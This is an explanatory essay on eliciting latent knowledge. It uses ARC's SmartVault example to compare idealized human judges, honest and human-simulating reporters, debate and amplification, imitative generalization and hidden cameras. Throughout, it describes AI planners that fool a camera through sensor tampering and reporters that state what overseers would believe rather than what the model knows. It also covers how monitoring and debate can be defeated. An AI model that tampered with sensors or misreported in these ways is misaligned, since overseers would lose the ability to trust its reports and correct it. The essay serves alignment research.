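# Idealized human verification as a standard for honest AI reports about sensor tampering

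## The diamond, the camera and the idealized human judge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in December 2021. Its report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an AI that guards a diamond and may end up fooling the camera that watches the diamond.

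One proposal for getting honest reports from such a system relies on an idealized human judge. This hypothetical judge has human concepts and aims, but more evidence, better inference, more knowledge or better tools than a real person. Under the ideal-judge standard, a report is correct when it matches what this judge would conclude. The protection this standard offers depends on how we improve the judge and on what a good enough fake could still hide from the judge.

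### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery can act in combinations too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches for an action sequence whose predicted footage would get a good rating.

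This search rates plans only by what the camera shows, so a plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same rating as one that loses it while the camera goes on showing it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and steals the real one. The human sees a diamond and approves, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photographs. Making the AI more capable does not fix this. It might easily be able to stop the thief and still have no reason to, because its reward depends on what the camera shows.

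People could decline to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may work so well that somebody will build them anyway, so they look for a remedy inside the system. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor had to determine what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. It could hardly have done that without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" the picture is false.

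The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added part of the model that answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, an honest reporter would say no, and the overseers could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked. The reporter is hard to train because nobody can supply reliable answers for the cases that matter most, which are the ones that fool people. The natural first attempt is to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it stays honest on the hard ones.

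### Two reporters with the same score

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values for all the variables. Working forwards from causes to effects is easy, but working backwards from an observation to its most likely explanation can be extremely hard.

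A sensible person can reason correctly and still be wrong about the diamond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human thinks a theft has a 5% chance of succeeding, that one successful theft in a hundred would leave a diamond visible on camera, and that an untouched diamond always shows up. If the footage shows a diamond, the human should put the chance that it is gone at 0.0005 divided by 0.9505, or about one in 1,900. But the predictor's net may also contain a variable for a flaw in the camera's software and another for whether the planned actions exploit it. If the flaw exists and the actions exploit it, the predictor assigns a high probability to the same footage after a theft.

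Real AI systems will reason in messier ways than the Bayes net does. Christiano and colleagues use it as a test case because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a method that fails in this simple, possible case doesn't meet that requirement.

The reporter that Christiano and colleagues want is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's inferences into the human's variables. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. They admit, though, that they have no precise way to specify the conversion in general, or even to say why one should always exist.

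They fear a reporter called the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the action sequence and works out what a human who saw them would believe. As they put it, the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe.

On the easy cases, the human was right every time, so both reporters always give the right answer. Training scores only the answers, so it scores both reporters equally. *ELK Proposal*, a later attempt at a solution, explains that the human simulator reproduces the process that made the labels. Perfect labels therefore favor neither reporter, but if the human mislabels even one case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher than the honest reporter. This doesn't prove that training would produce the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the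 method rules it out.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator has learned to reason for itself, roughly as a human would, when it could have looked the answer up in the predictor. It need not be flattering anyone, whereas Astral Codex Ten describes it as telling its programmers what they expect to hear. Reasoning for itself may be simpler to learn when the predictor is huge and its concepts are foreign, but the reporter's ability then extends little beyond the questions that people could already answer. This reading seems the better one, and it implies that replacing the human with a shrewder one does not by itself turn a simulator into a translator. A reporter that copies the shrewder human reasons better from the footage and the actions, but it still never consults the predictor about the diamond.

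### What counts as a failure

An AI can give a wrong answer innocently, or an odd answer to an odd question. To exclude these cases, Christiano and colleagues accept a counterexample to a training method only if it meets three conditions.

- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question put to them to clarify the terms.
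- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete that a human easily grasps, and what happened is a central example of, say, robbery. A thief who whips the diamond away and leaves a fake provides one. A thief who replaces its atoms one by one over many years does not.
- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

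The convincing fake meets all three conditions. If a model foresees the swap well enough to predict the footage, and can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, it has what it needs to answer whether the diamond is still in the room. The human only has to understand what it would mean for the diamond to be gone, even if he can't follow the robbery.

The third condition is the loosest, because Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and rely on human judgment to settle proposed counterexamples. They list some signs that a model knows a fact: the fact has observable effects, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks it, and that tracking is part of why the model predicts well. They think this is enough for now because the methods proposed so far fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

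They also restrict themselves to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the human and have an answer that would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". That person, who closely resembles the idealized human, appears surprisingly early, but is used here only to separate clear questions from unclear ones.

### Improving the judge

A human judge of the SmartVault can fail because the evidence misleads him. The photograph on the lens could fool him even though he knows what photographs and lenses are, and a look from another angle would correct him. He can also fail because he lacks the concepts to understand what happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors, under conditions that look harmless, by physical principles that no human has grasped. The judge could see every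 relevant measurement and still notice nothing wrong. The first failure calls for a better view and the second for an understanding of the physics, and either remedy does little for the other failure.

There are four main ways to improve him.

The mildest idealization is more careful inference. The judge has the same evidence and understanding of the world as a real observer, but draws every conclusion they support. A real observer may miss a software flaw that he would recognize at once if he thought to check for it, whereas the judge checks for every such flaw.

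The idealized judge could also know more. People learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, and AI assistants might speed this up enormously. A judge taught this way might come to understand the transistors. But there is a limit to how much the judge can change, because he must keep the concept of a diamond to answer questions about diamonds.

More sensors would give the judge more evidence. Cameras could watch one another, and an inspector could walk into the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues count such an inspector as one more sensor, and fear that in the worst case the AI would incapacitate him and write the report itself. They don't object to careful monitoring, but they would rather not rely on it because they think it may fail against sophisticated enough plans. They also regard it as a bad sign if the owners must keep adding cameras to protect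 the diamond from their own security system.

Or he could have access to the AI's internals. He would then study how the predictor computes its forecast of the footage and try to identify which parts of the computation represent the diamond. If he succeeded, he could find the theft there instead of inferring it from traces in the room. Of the four improvements, only this one directs him to the predictor's internal representations, which the direct translator uses to answer questions.

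### How well a fake can hide

Which improvement helps depends on how thoroughly someone has covered up the theft, so it is useful to grade fakes by what it would take to tell them from the real thing.

| What would expose the fake | Example |
|---|---|
| A second look at the same footage | A false screen in front of the camera, which later rips in view |
| Another camera | A photograph taped over the first camera's lens |
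| Physical inspection | A replica on the pedestal that looks perfect from every angle |
| Concepts that humans lack | Tampering that leaves traces, but only in physics nobody has worked out |
| Nothing that any observer could do | A theft whose every trace the thief has removed or forged for good |

The grade applies to the whole cover-up rather than to its central trick. If exotic physics disables a single camera, a second camera of a different make would still reveal the tampering. The tampering reaches the fourth row only if the attacker also defeats the other cameras and the inspector. A capable planner has a motive to do this whenever the overseers would reject a plan that left the ordinary clues in place.

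The last row is the hardest to reconcile with ARC's third condition. If no later observation will depend on where the real diamond went, tracking it does little to help a predictor trained only to forecast observations. *Is ELK enough?* gives an example based on the film *The Matrix*, in which some plans end with the observations coming from a simulated world that has its own diamond. For efficiency, a predictor might reuse its old diamond variable for the simulated diamond, and the answer to the question about the diamond would then be "yes" regardless of what had happened to the physical one. The essay presents this design as possible and somewhat efficient, without claiming it is especially likely. It also suggests a partial solution. The predictor would still have to represent the fact that the plan leads into the simulation, so an overseer who asked about that might get a true answer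 even though the answer about the diamond was no longer reliable.

### Three jobs for one judge

People can appeal to an idealized judge for different purposes, and a fake that fools him matters differently in each.

The idealized judge's verdict can serve as evidence. If someone with every camera and another century of physics would conclude that the diamond is there, that is a strong reason to believe it, much as a good jeweller's opinion is a reason to believe that a stone is real. Good evidence sometimes misleads, and a replica that fools the judge causes an ordinary mistake of this kind.

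The idealized judge's verdicts can also serve as training labels. Training then rewards the reporter for answering as he would, or as the nearest available approximation to him would. A replica that fools him puts a false answer into the training data, which favors the human simulator over the direct translator. Even if nothing fools him during training, the earlier difficulty recurs, because a reporter that simulates the improved judge will fit his labels as well as an honest one does. Christiano and colleagues still call a reporter that copies a greatly improved human a "human simulator".

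Taken literally, the ideal-judge standard lets the judge's verdict define the correct answer. If he would conclude that the diamond is in the room, then "the diamond is in the room" is the correct report, and a replica that convinces him has caused no mistake. Whether this makes the standard a form of verificationism, the family of views that tie a statement's meaning or truth to the possibility of verifying it, is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues do not use their judges this way. Their conditions refer to things "out there in the world", and when they improve a judge, they ask what could still deceive him. That question makes sense only if the diamond can be gone while he is sure it is there.

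## A judge who draws every conclusion the footage allows

A judge who reasons perfectly can infer a great deal that he cannot see, even with only an ordinary observer's evidence and knowledge. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed, and roughly where it was, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Gottfried Galle first observed the planet in September 1846, it was only one degree from its calculated position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example of a latent variable, one that an observer cannot see and has to infer. The diamond's real location is also latent to someone watching the SmartVault on camera. But a competent thief will try to remove every clue to that location, whereas nobody was trying to hide Neptune's pull on Uranus.

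*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post that the report by Christiano and colleagues later superseded, defines this judge exactly. His world model consists of a set of possible histories of the world, a probability for each history, a set of possible observations, and a rule O that gives the observations each history would produce. When he observes something, he discards every history that would have produced different observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Then he answers from what remains. For a question q and observations ω, where s stands for a history:

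HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

He therefore gives the same answer whenever his observations are the same. Suppose that in one scenario a cat is in the room, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to play a video of a cat. If the two videos match, he will say in both cases that there is a cat, because he thinks a real cat is more likely than a hacker playing a video of one.

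### Labels from the person who planned the break-in

Christiano and colleagues arrive at this judge while trying to defeat the human simulator with better training data. They look for a labeler who knows more than the footage shows, rather than relying on people who only watch it.

The proposed candidate is a trusted human who operates the vault herself and tries to fool the other humans who are watching. Afterwards she, rather than the watchers, labels what happened. She doesn't need to be smarter than they are, because she chose the actions and knows what they were for.

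Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and bases her plan on flaw 9. An observer who studies the video and the actions thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. He knows enough to understand flaw 9, but he never thought of it. If his three ideas were a random draw from the hundred, there would be a 3% chance that they included flaw 9. People think alike, so the true chance is probably higher, but he would still miss many tricks.

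A reporter that simulates this observer will miss the same tricks, and the operator's label will count against it each time. The direct translator does better because it relies on the predictor, which usually has to find the flaw to forecast the footage. The operator may occasionally think of a trick that fools the predictor as well, and then the label will count against the direct translator too. Otherwise, unlike the original labels, these labels favor honesty.

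For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that all humans share the same world model. If people know different things, the overseers could ask each person to label the cases they understand, and the "human world model" would be an informal combination of everyone's models.

### A reporter that checks all hundred flaws

The advantage does not last, because the operator builds even her most devious plan from things humans know about, and the observer could follow it if she explained it. A reporter could therefore work out the plan without consulting the predictor about the diamond, if it searched the human world model more thoroughly than the observer did.

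A reporter that performs perfect inference in that model would work out the true joint probability of all the human's variables from the video and the actions. This is like simulating an observer who checks systematically for all hundred flaws. Such an observer would find that the actions exploit flaw 9, so the reporter would report tampering. It would match every other label the operator supplies in the same way, using only the predicted footage from the predictor. The improved labels therefore would not distinguish this simulation of the judge from the direct translator.

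No real reporter could reason this well, because exact inference can require far too much computation. An operator can write and encrypt a message in a moment, but an observer with the same abilities who sees only the encrypted text would need exponentially more time to recover the message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

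But the bad reporter only has to match the direct translator on the training cases, and the direct translator cannot report what the predictor has not inferred. If the operator hides her tampering behind a cipher that the predictor cannot break, both reporters may get the answer wrong. If the predictor foresees that her trick will leave the footage looking normal, it must have identified the trick. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter doing the best inference it can in the human world model will then identify the trick too. So best-effort inference fits the labels as well as direct translation does.

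That last step is the weakest part of the argument. The predictor may have found the flaw through its own concepts and an enormous amount of computation, and a fresh search through human concepts might take much longer or not find it at all. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this gap and see an opportunity in it. The predictor has already done its inference by the time anyone asks a question, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while a reporter that simulates the judge has to start again. If the overseers penalized reporters for computing time and trained them on hard enough problems, an honest reporter might need less computation than one that simulates the judge.

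Those cases are difficult to find because they must be hard for a reporter that uses human reasoning, yet the predictor must have solved them, which rules out a good cipher. Translation may also be slow, since the direct translator might have to read a great many of the ten trillion variables in the predictor's net to answer one question. And there might be some other way for the bad reporter to save time. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that a clever dataset would overcome all these problems, and they leave the question for further research.

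### An attack that no human could have planned

The operator can only label tricks that a human could devise. A superhuman AI running the vault could use others, such as the transistor attack, which corrupts the camera's memory through physics that no human knows.

The judge's world model may include the actions, the camera and its memory, but nothing in it connects these actions with corrupted memory. He can apply the model flawlessly and still give tampering no more than the small probability he would give any unexplained glitch. The predictor's net does contain the connection, so the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the reporter doing its best in the human world model reports that it is safe. The training labels favored neither reporter.

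Asking the operator to carry out a few of these attacks and label them wouldn't help, because she could only do so by accident. She wouldn't know she had done it, and would probably say that the diamond was safe. A reporter that predicts how a human operator would answer could therefore end up simulating an operator who has carried out an attack without noticing.

Christiano and colleagues concede that a human is very unlikely to hit on the right actions by luck, and that a good reasoner with realistic uncertainty wouldn't consider luck the most likely explanation. But they think a reporter could still generalize this way, because it would never have encountered anything so improbable in training. The more likely explanation might also be worse. For example, somebody may have assassinated the operator, and a more intelligent AI may be making her decisions. A reporter that kept predicting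 "the operator's" answers would then presumably be predicting that AI's answers.

Training can go wrong even without exotic physics, when the judge has every concept he needs. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result in a setting where the AI and the humans describe the world with the same variables and all make the best possible use of their world models. The evaluator rewards answers that agree with his own best guess. Friedl and colleagues even assume that his model is correct, so his only handicap is that he cannot observe everything.

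Suppose this evaluator judges every training case correctly but would misjudge some case outside the training set. Friedl and colleagues show that training may then produce an AI that simulates him, if the training method is indifferent among AIs that perform optimally in training. In their example, an engineer labels snippets of computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if all his labels are right, the AI may have learned to predict either which code is correct or which code he would call correct. These predictions differ only for bugs too subtle for him to catch. If he makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally under the training objective simulates him.

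The theorem about perfect labels shows only that training may go wrong, and much depends on its assumption that training is indifferent among solutions. Real training methods do favor some solutions, perhaps simpler or faster ones. The penalty on computing time was meant to settle whether that preference helps the honest AI or the simulator, but the theorem leaves this open.

### A hundred and ten plans that look the same

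A small example with invented numbers shows what better reasoning can and cannot do for the judge. The planner considers 1,000,000 plans for the vault. Ten protect the diamond, 100 lose it but produce a perfect fake, and the other 999,890 visibly fail. The 110 plans that end with a diamond on the screen look identical on camera, and their actions are too complicated for the judge to learn anything from them. Since the planner chooses based on the predicted footage, it will choose one of the 110.

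The planner discards every plan whose footage would look bad, which leaves 110 plans that could reach the judge. Perfect fakes are rare, at one plan in ten thousand, but plans that really protect the diamond are rarer still, at one in a hundred thousand, so 100 of the 110 are fakes. A careless judge ignores the planner's selection and considers only how rare fakes are. He concludes that a diamond on the screen is almost certainly a diamond in the room, so he calls all 110 plans safe and is wrong about the 100 fakes.

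A judge who allows for this gets:

P(fake | the diamond looks safe) = 100 / (100 + 10) ≈ 91%

The careful judge does much better than the careless one, who would have approved a plan that probably loses the diamond. But the careful judge still has to give each of the 110 plans a 91% chance of losing it. The footage is equally likely under all of them, so it gives him no reason to suspect one more than another, and another thousand years of thought would not supply the missing evidence. The predictor may well contain the information that identifies the ten genuine plans, but without it the judge can only reject all 110 and lose those ten, or accept one and take the 91% risk.

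Demanding more impressive footage could make the odds worse. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* points out that corrupted sensors may show a level of security that nobody could really achieve. A real defense of the vault might include an alarm or a scuffle at the door. If the overseers insisted on footage without either, they might reject the ten genuine plans and keep the hundred fakes.

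The careful judge's 91% also depends on his knowing how common the fakes are. Christiano and colleagues give an example, again with invented numbers, in which he doesn't know this. Across a range of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. But some of the action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering in those cases at 49%. The humans can see the repeated access but don't realize that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%. When the diamond looks safe, a judge who reasons perfectly from the human figures weighs 1% against 1% and puts the chance of a fake at about 50%. With the predictor's figures, he would put it at about 98%.

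An error like this might reveal the bad reporter. The predictor expects the diamond to look safe in about half of the cases with repeated memory access. A reporter that simulates the judge will split that half evenly, reporting tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but hardly ever both together. The direct translator will report tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, with no tendency for one to exclude the other. Overseers could compare answers across many cases and penalize reports that tend to exclude each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until this pattern disappeared, but they don't consider the matter settled.

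The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the 197 entries to a contest for solutions, describes a simpler check that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the footage is identical, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator will not. However, a reporter can also earn the reward by varying its answers at random. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness and pick each possible world with the probability the judge would give it.

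On the 110 plans, such a reporter would call about ten safe and about a hundred fake, which is the right proportion. On average, fewer than one of the ten it called safe would protect the diamond. It would classify about 83% of the plans correctly, compared with about 91% for a judge who called them all fake.

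## A judge taught by AI-assisted science

The operator who labels her own break-ins cannot label an attack that no human could have planned, such as the one that exploits unknown transistor physics. One remedy is to teach her the physics. Ordinary science may be too slow to keep up with an AI that learns quickly, so Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants do much of the work. She would then use what the assistants taught her to plan and label new break-ins. A reporter that reasons perfectly in the old human world model would mislabel these, because that model leaves out the new physics.

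But the assistants might mislead her, and she could not check a new theory of transistors on her own. Debate and iterated amplification are meant to address this problem. Both train the assistants only on tasks that people can keep breaking into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece directly.

### Debate and amplification

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a human decides which one won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a shared library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation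 describes a different version. The human then only has to check which version the program uses, without having to understand the whole change.

Iterated amplification builds an answer up from small pieces. Beth Barnes, who has worked on both amplification and debate, explained it in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. A person does many small tasks, and a model learns to imitate her. She then takes on larger tasks and passes parts of them to this model, while a second model learns to imitate the two working together. The process repeats with the second model as her helper. If she always passes on ten parts, the second model imitates the work of 11 people, the third 111, and the seventh more than a million. In a debate, two models would instead each propose an answer to the whole task and criticize the other's.

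The early theory of debate was encouraging. The researchers who proposed the method in 2018 proved that a judge with modest computing power could get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

With debaters like that, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits he must read. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation that takes about a million logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate it is and three more for its inputs and claimed output, which is enough to decide the debate. For every problem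 that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits he must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limits. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The researchers changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

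They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. An honest debater can show that it has factors by running a standard test for prime numbers and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could factor the number by halving the range of possible factors about a thousand times.

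Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The arguments about physics were harder to dismiss. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would have about an even chance of being true if his answer were wrong. He argues that it supports his answer, then repeats the process with other claims. After enough rounds, some of his claims are almost certainly false, and by assuming false claims he can defend nearly anything. He can't tell which claims are false any better than his opponent can.

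Honest arguments could look much the same. Two each reached about thirty steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favor the honest side, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to how experts know things. An expert may rely on concepts that took years of experience to acquire, and an argument that avoids those concepts may be so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it. AI systems could have the same trouble. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short when an AI judges its steps may be infeasibly long in a form a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore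 be fairly short, or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 method, lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but the debater has to write out the entire argument in steps a human can judge. For the computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Later methods try to avoid this work by using arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

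Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues until it reaches a question simple enough for the human to answer. The prover earns more points the further off the estimates turn out to be in the direction it named.

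Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can come out ahead whatever the estimator does, provided the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. They also prove that, averaged over many questions, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low even when the argument is unstable. But the method rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish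 a correct unstable argument from an incorrect one. An early preprint defined stability in a way that invalidated the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

The estimator is supposed to need only somewhat more computing power than the prover. But the bound in the theorem includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if each claim splits into very few subclaims.

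*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice, who defends the claim, says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and her opponent Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If Alice relied on only 50 papers, one mistake could overturn the result, and Bob would win immediately by showing that her argument was too sensitive to errors.

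The paper that Bob picks becomes the next claim to debate. If he has at least a one in four chance of picking correctly at each of five levels, he will catch a false claim in at least one of every 1,024 debates on average, and about 4,700 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every branch of an argument that splits into 99 parts at each level would take about 9.5 billion checks. This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a method that uses the human only as a source of verdicts cannot work with substantially fewer verdicts on the same argument.

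All of these theorems assume the human judges the simplest questions correctly. That is a much milder idealization than a judge who can't be fooled about the diamond, but the results are sensitive to it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from his verdicts. For some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right. If he errs in k rounds, every learner makes at least some constant multiple of d × k mistakes. With d = 20, ten bad verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of bad labels.

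The theorems also assume that an argument in human-sized steps exists. This assumption may be the more serious gap for the SmartVault, since Lechner and colleagues suspect that an AI's main advantage will be facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in the worst case, probably because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

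### When predicting is cheaper than explaining

Christiano and colleagues also use AlphaFold to argue that even honest teaching may leave the judge too ignorant. They assume that debate or amplification works and that the assistants report what they find as well as they can. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to these methods, and he considered the most severe to be those that remain even under these assumptions.

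The predictor gets its world model by gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent will make any change that improves the predictions, whether or not anybody can understand it, while science changes the human world model only in ways that people understand. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Training a future AlphaFold to predict how a protein folds might take a fraction of the compute needed to train a system that could also explain to a person why it folds that way.

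The amount of computation matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more than training the same AI without any safeguards. If honesty took much more computation, people would be tempted to do without it. So the judge can learn only as much as this limit allows. A reporter that reasons as well as it can in his improved world model will fit every label he gives, but it will miss any tampering that depends on something he never had time to learn.

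Nobody has shown that explanation takes this many resources. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. They think the two are unlikely to differ deeply over physics, where science might well be the more efficient method. They worry more about predictors that reason in messy ways that people have no words for. If they had to protect a real system, they would still push debate and amplification as far as possible, because better-informed labels might catch many bad reporters.

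Even if the argument about computing is right, it applies only to a judge taught with a limited amount of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computing, the overseers have another 10 for teaching the judge, and explaining the transistor attack would take 1,000. After 10 units of teaching, he says that the diamond is safe, but after 1,000 he could look at the same footage and actions and see that the actions corrupt the camera's memory. The argument therefore doesn't show that any tampering would escape a judge who could go on learning forever. Such a judge might still miss some tampering, because he could understand all the physics and lack the evidence.

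Whether this saves the ideal-judge standard depends on how people want to use it. Training labels have to come from a judge with realistic resources, and the argument succeeds against such a judge. It doesn't apply to a judge with unlimited resources, so people can still define the correct report as the one he would give. But nobody can consult that judge, so his verdicts can't be used to train a reporter.

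### A world model without a diamond

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, people could use it to improve their own world model. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the aim as giving overseers access to everything the AI knows.

The method starts from the set of all changes that people could make to their world model. For the SmartVault, one such change might be a new account of how transistors behave. A model learns to predict what forecasts a human with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change. A search then looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. The operator adopts that change and uses the improved world model to plan break-ins and label the results. If this works, she gets the best world model that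 the available computing power can find, without having to reach it through ordinary science. Christiano and colleagues regard the proposal as even more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume that the technical problems can be solved.

They hope the search would add the transistors and leave the diamond alone. But apart from the penalty, it rewards only good forecasts, and the world model that forecasts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". For example, an AI might predict the distant future from unfamiliar principles about society that don't involve what any individual believes or wants. An operator who adopted a world model with no variable for the diamond could say what the camera would show, but might be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. It could be worse if the new model kept the variable but changed its meaning, because she might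 keep answering questions about "the diamond" without noticing that she was describing something else.

People might avoid this by using gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors and keeping their ordinary understanding of everything else. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside because, in the worst case, the most useful world models will be broad and incomprehensible. A bigger budget wouldn't obviously help either, since there is no particular reason to expect a longer search for better forecasts to produce a model that includes the diamond again.

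### Finding the diamond again

Christiano and colleagues think the problem may still be solvable, because people might be able to understand the predictor's world model once they have it, even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, a computer that can run it, and software that turns the results into video. Working out the rules of the simulation might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the program running, people might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. The right correspondence might also be obvious once somebody found it, and people could then use it to train an honest reporter.

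This hope lacks an account of how people would know they had the right correspondence. Christiano and colleagues want to describe a procedure that would work for any world model the predictor might have. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry it out, but they want to be convinced that a team of people and AI assistants could do so eventually. A judge with an unlimited budget would also need such a procedure, because more time helps him only if he can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

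A correspondence can seem obviously right and still be wrong. People might match their idea of the diamond's location to a part of the predictor that tracks where an observer would think the diamond is. A reporter trained on that match would again be the human simulator.

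## A judge who could inspect the room

A judge who knows all the physics he needs may still have only one camera's footage as evidence. Several people have proposed ways to use extra sensors against the AI in the SmartVault, including sensors that nobody ever builds.

### Cameras the AI does not know about

John Maxwell, who won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions to ELK, suggested that the owners secretly install a second, closed-circuit camera that would not appear in the AI's model of the vault. The AI's planning would then not select for plans that fool this camera, so the owners could use its footage to check whether the AI really guards the diamond. They should not check too often, though. If they keep adjusting the AI based on the hidden footage, they may end up with one that merely looks good on both cameras, just as a test becomes less informative once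 researchers have tuned a model against it.

Paul Christiano considered a version in which the owners use the extra sensors to improve the training labels. The predictor predicts only the first camera's footage, but the human sees footage from every camera before answering questions. The human will then notice some tampering that the first camera doesn't show, and a reporter that simulates someone watching only that camera will get those cases wrong.

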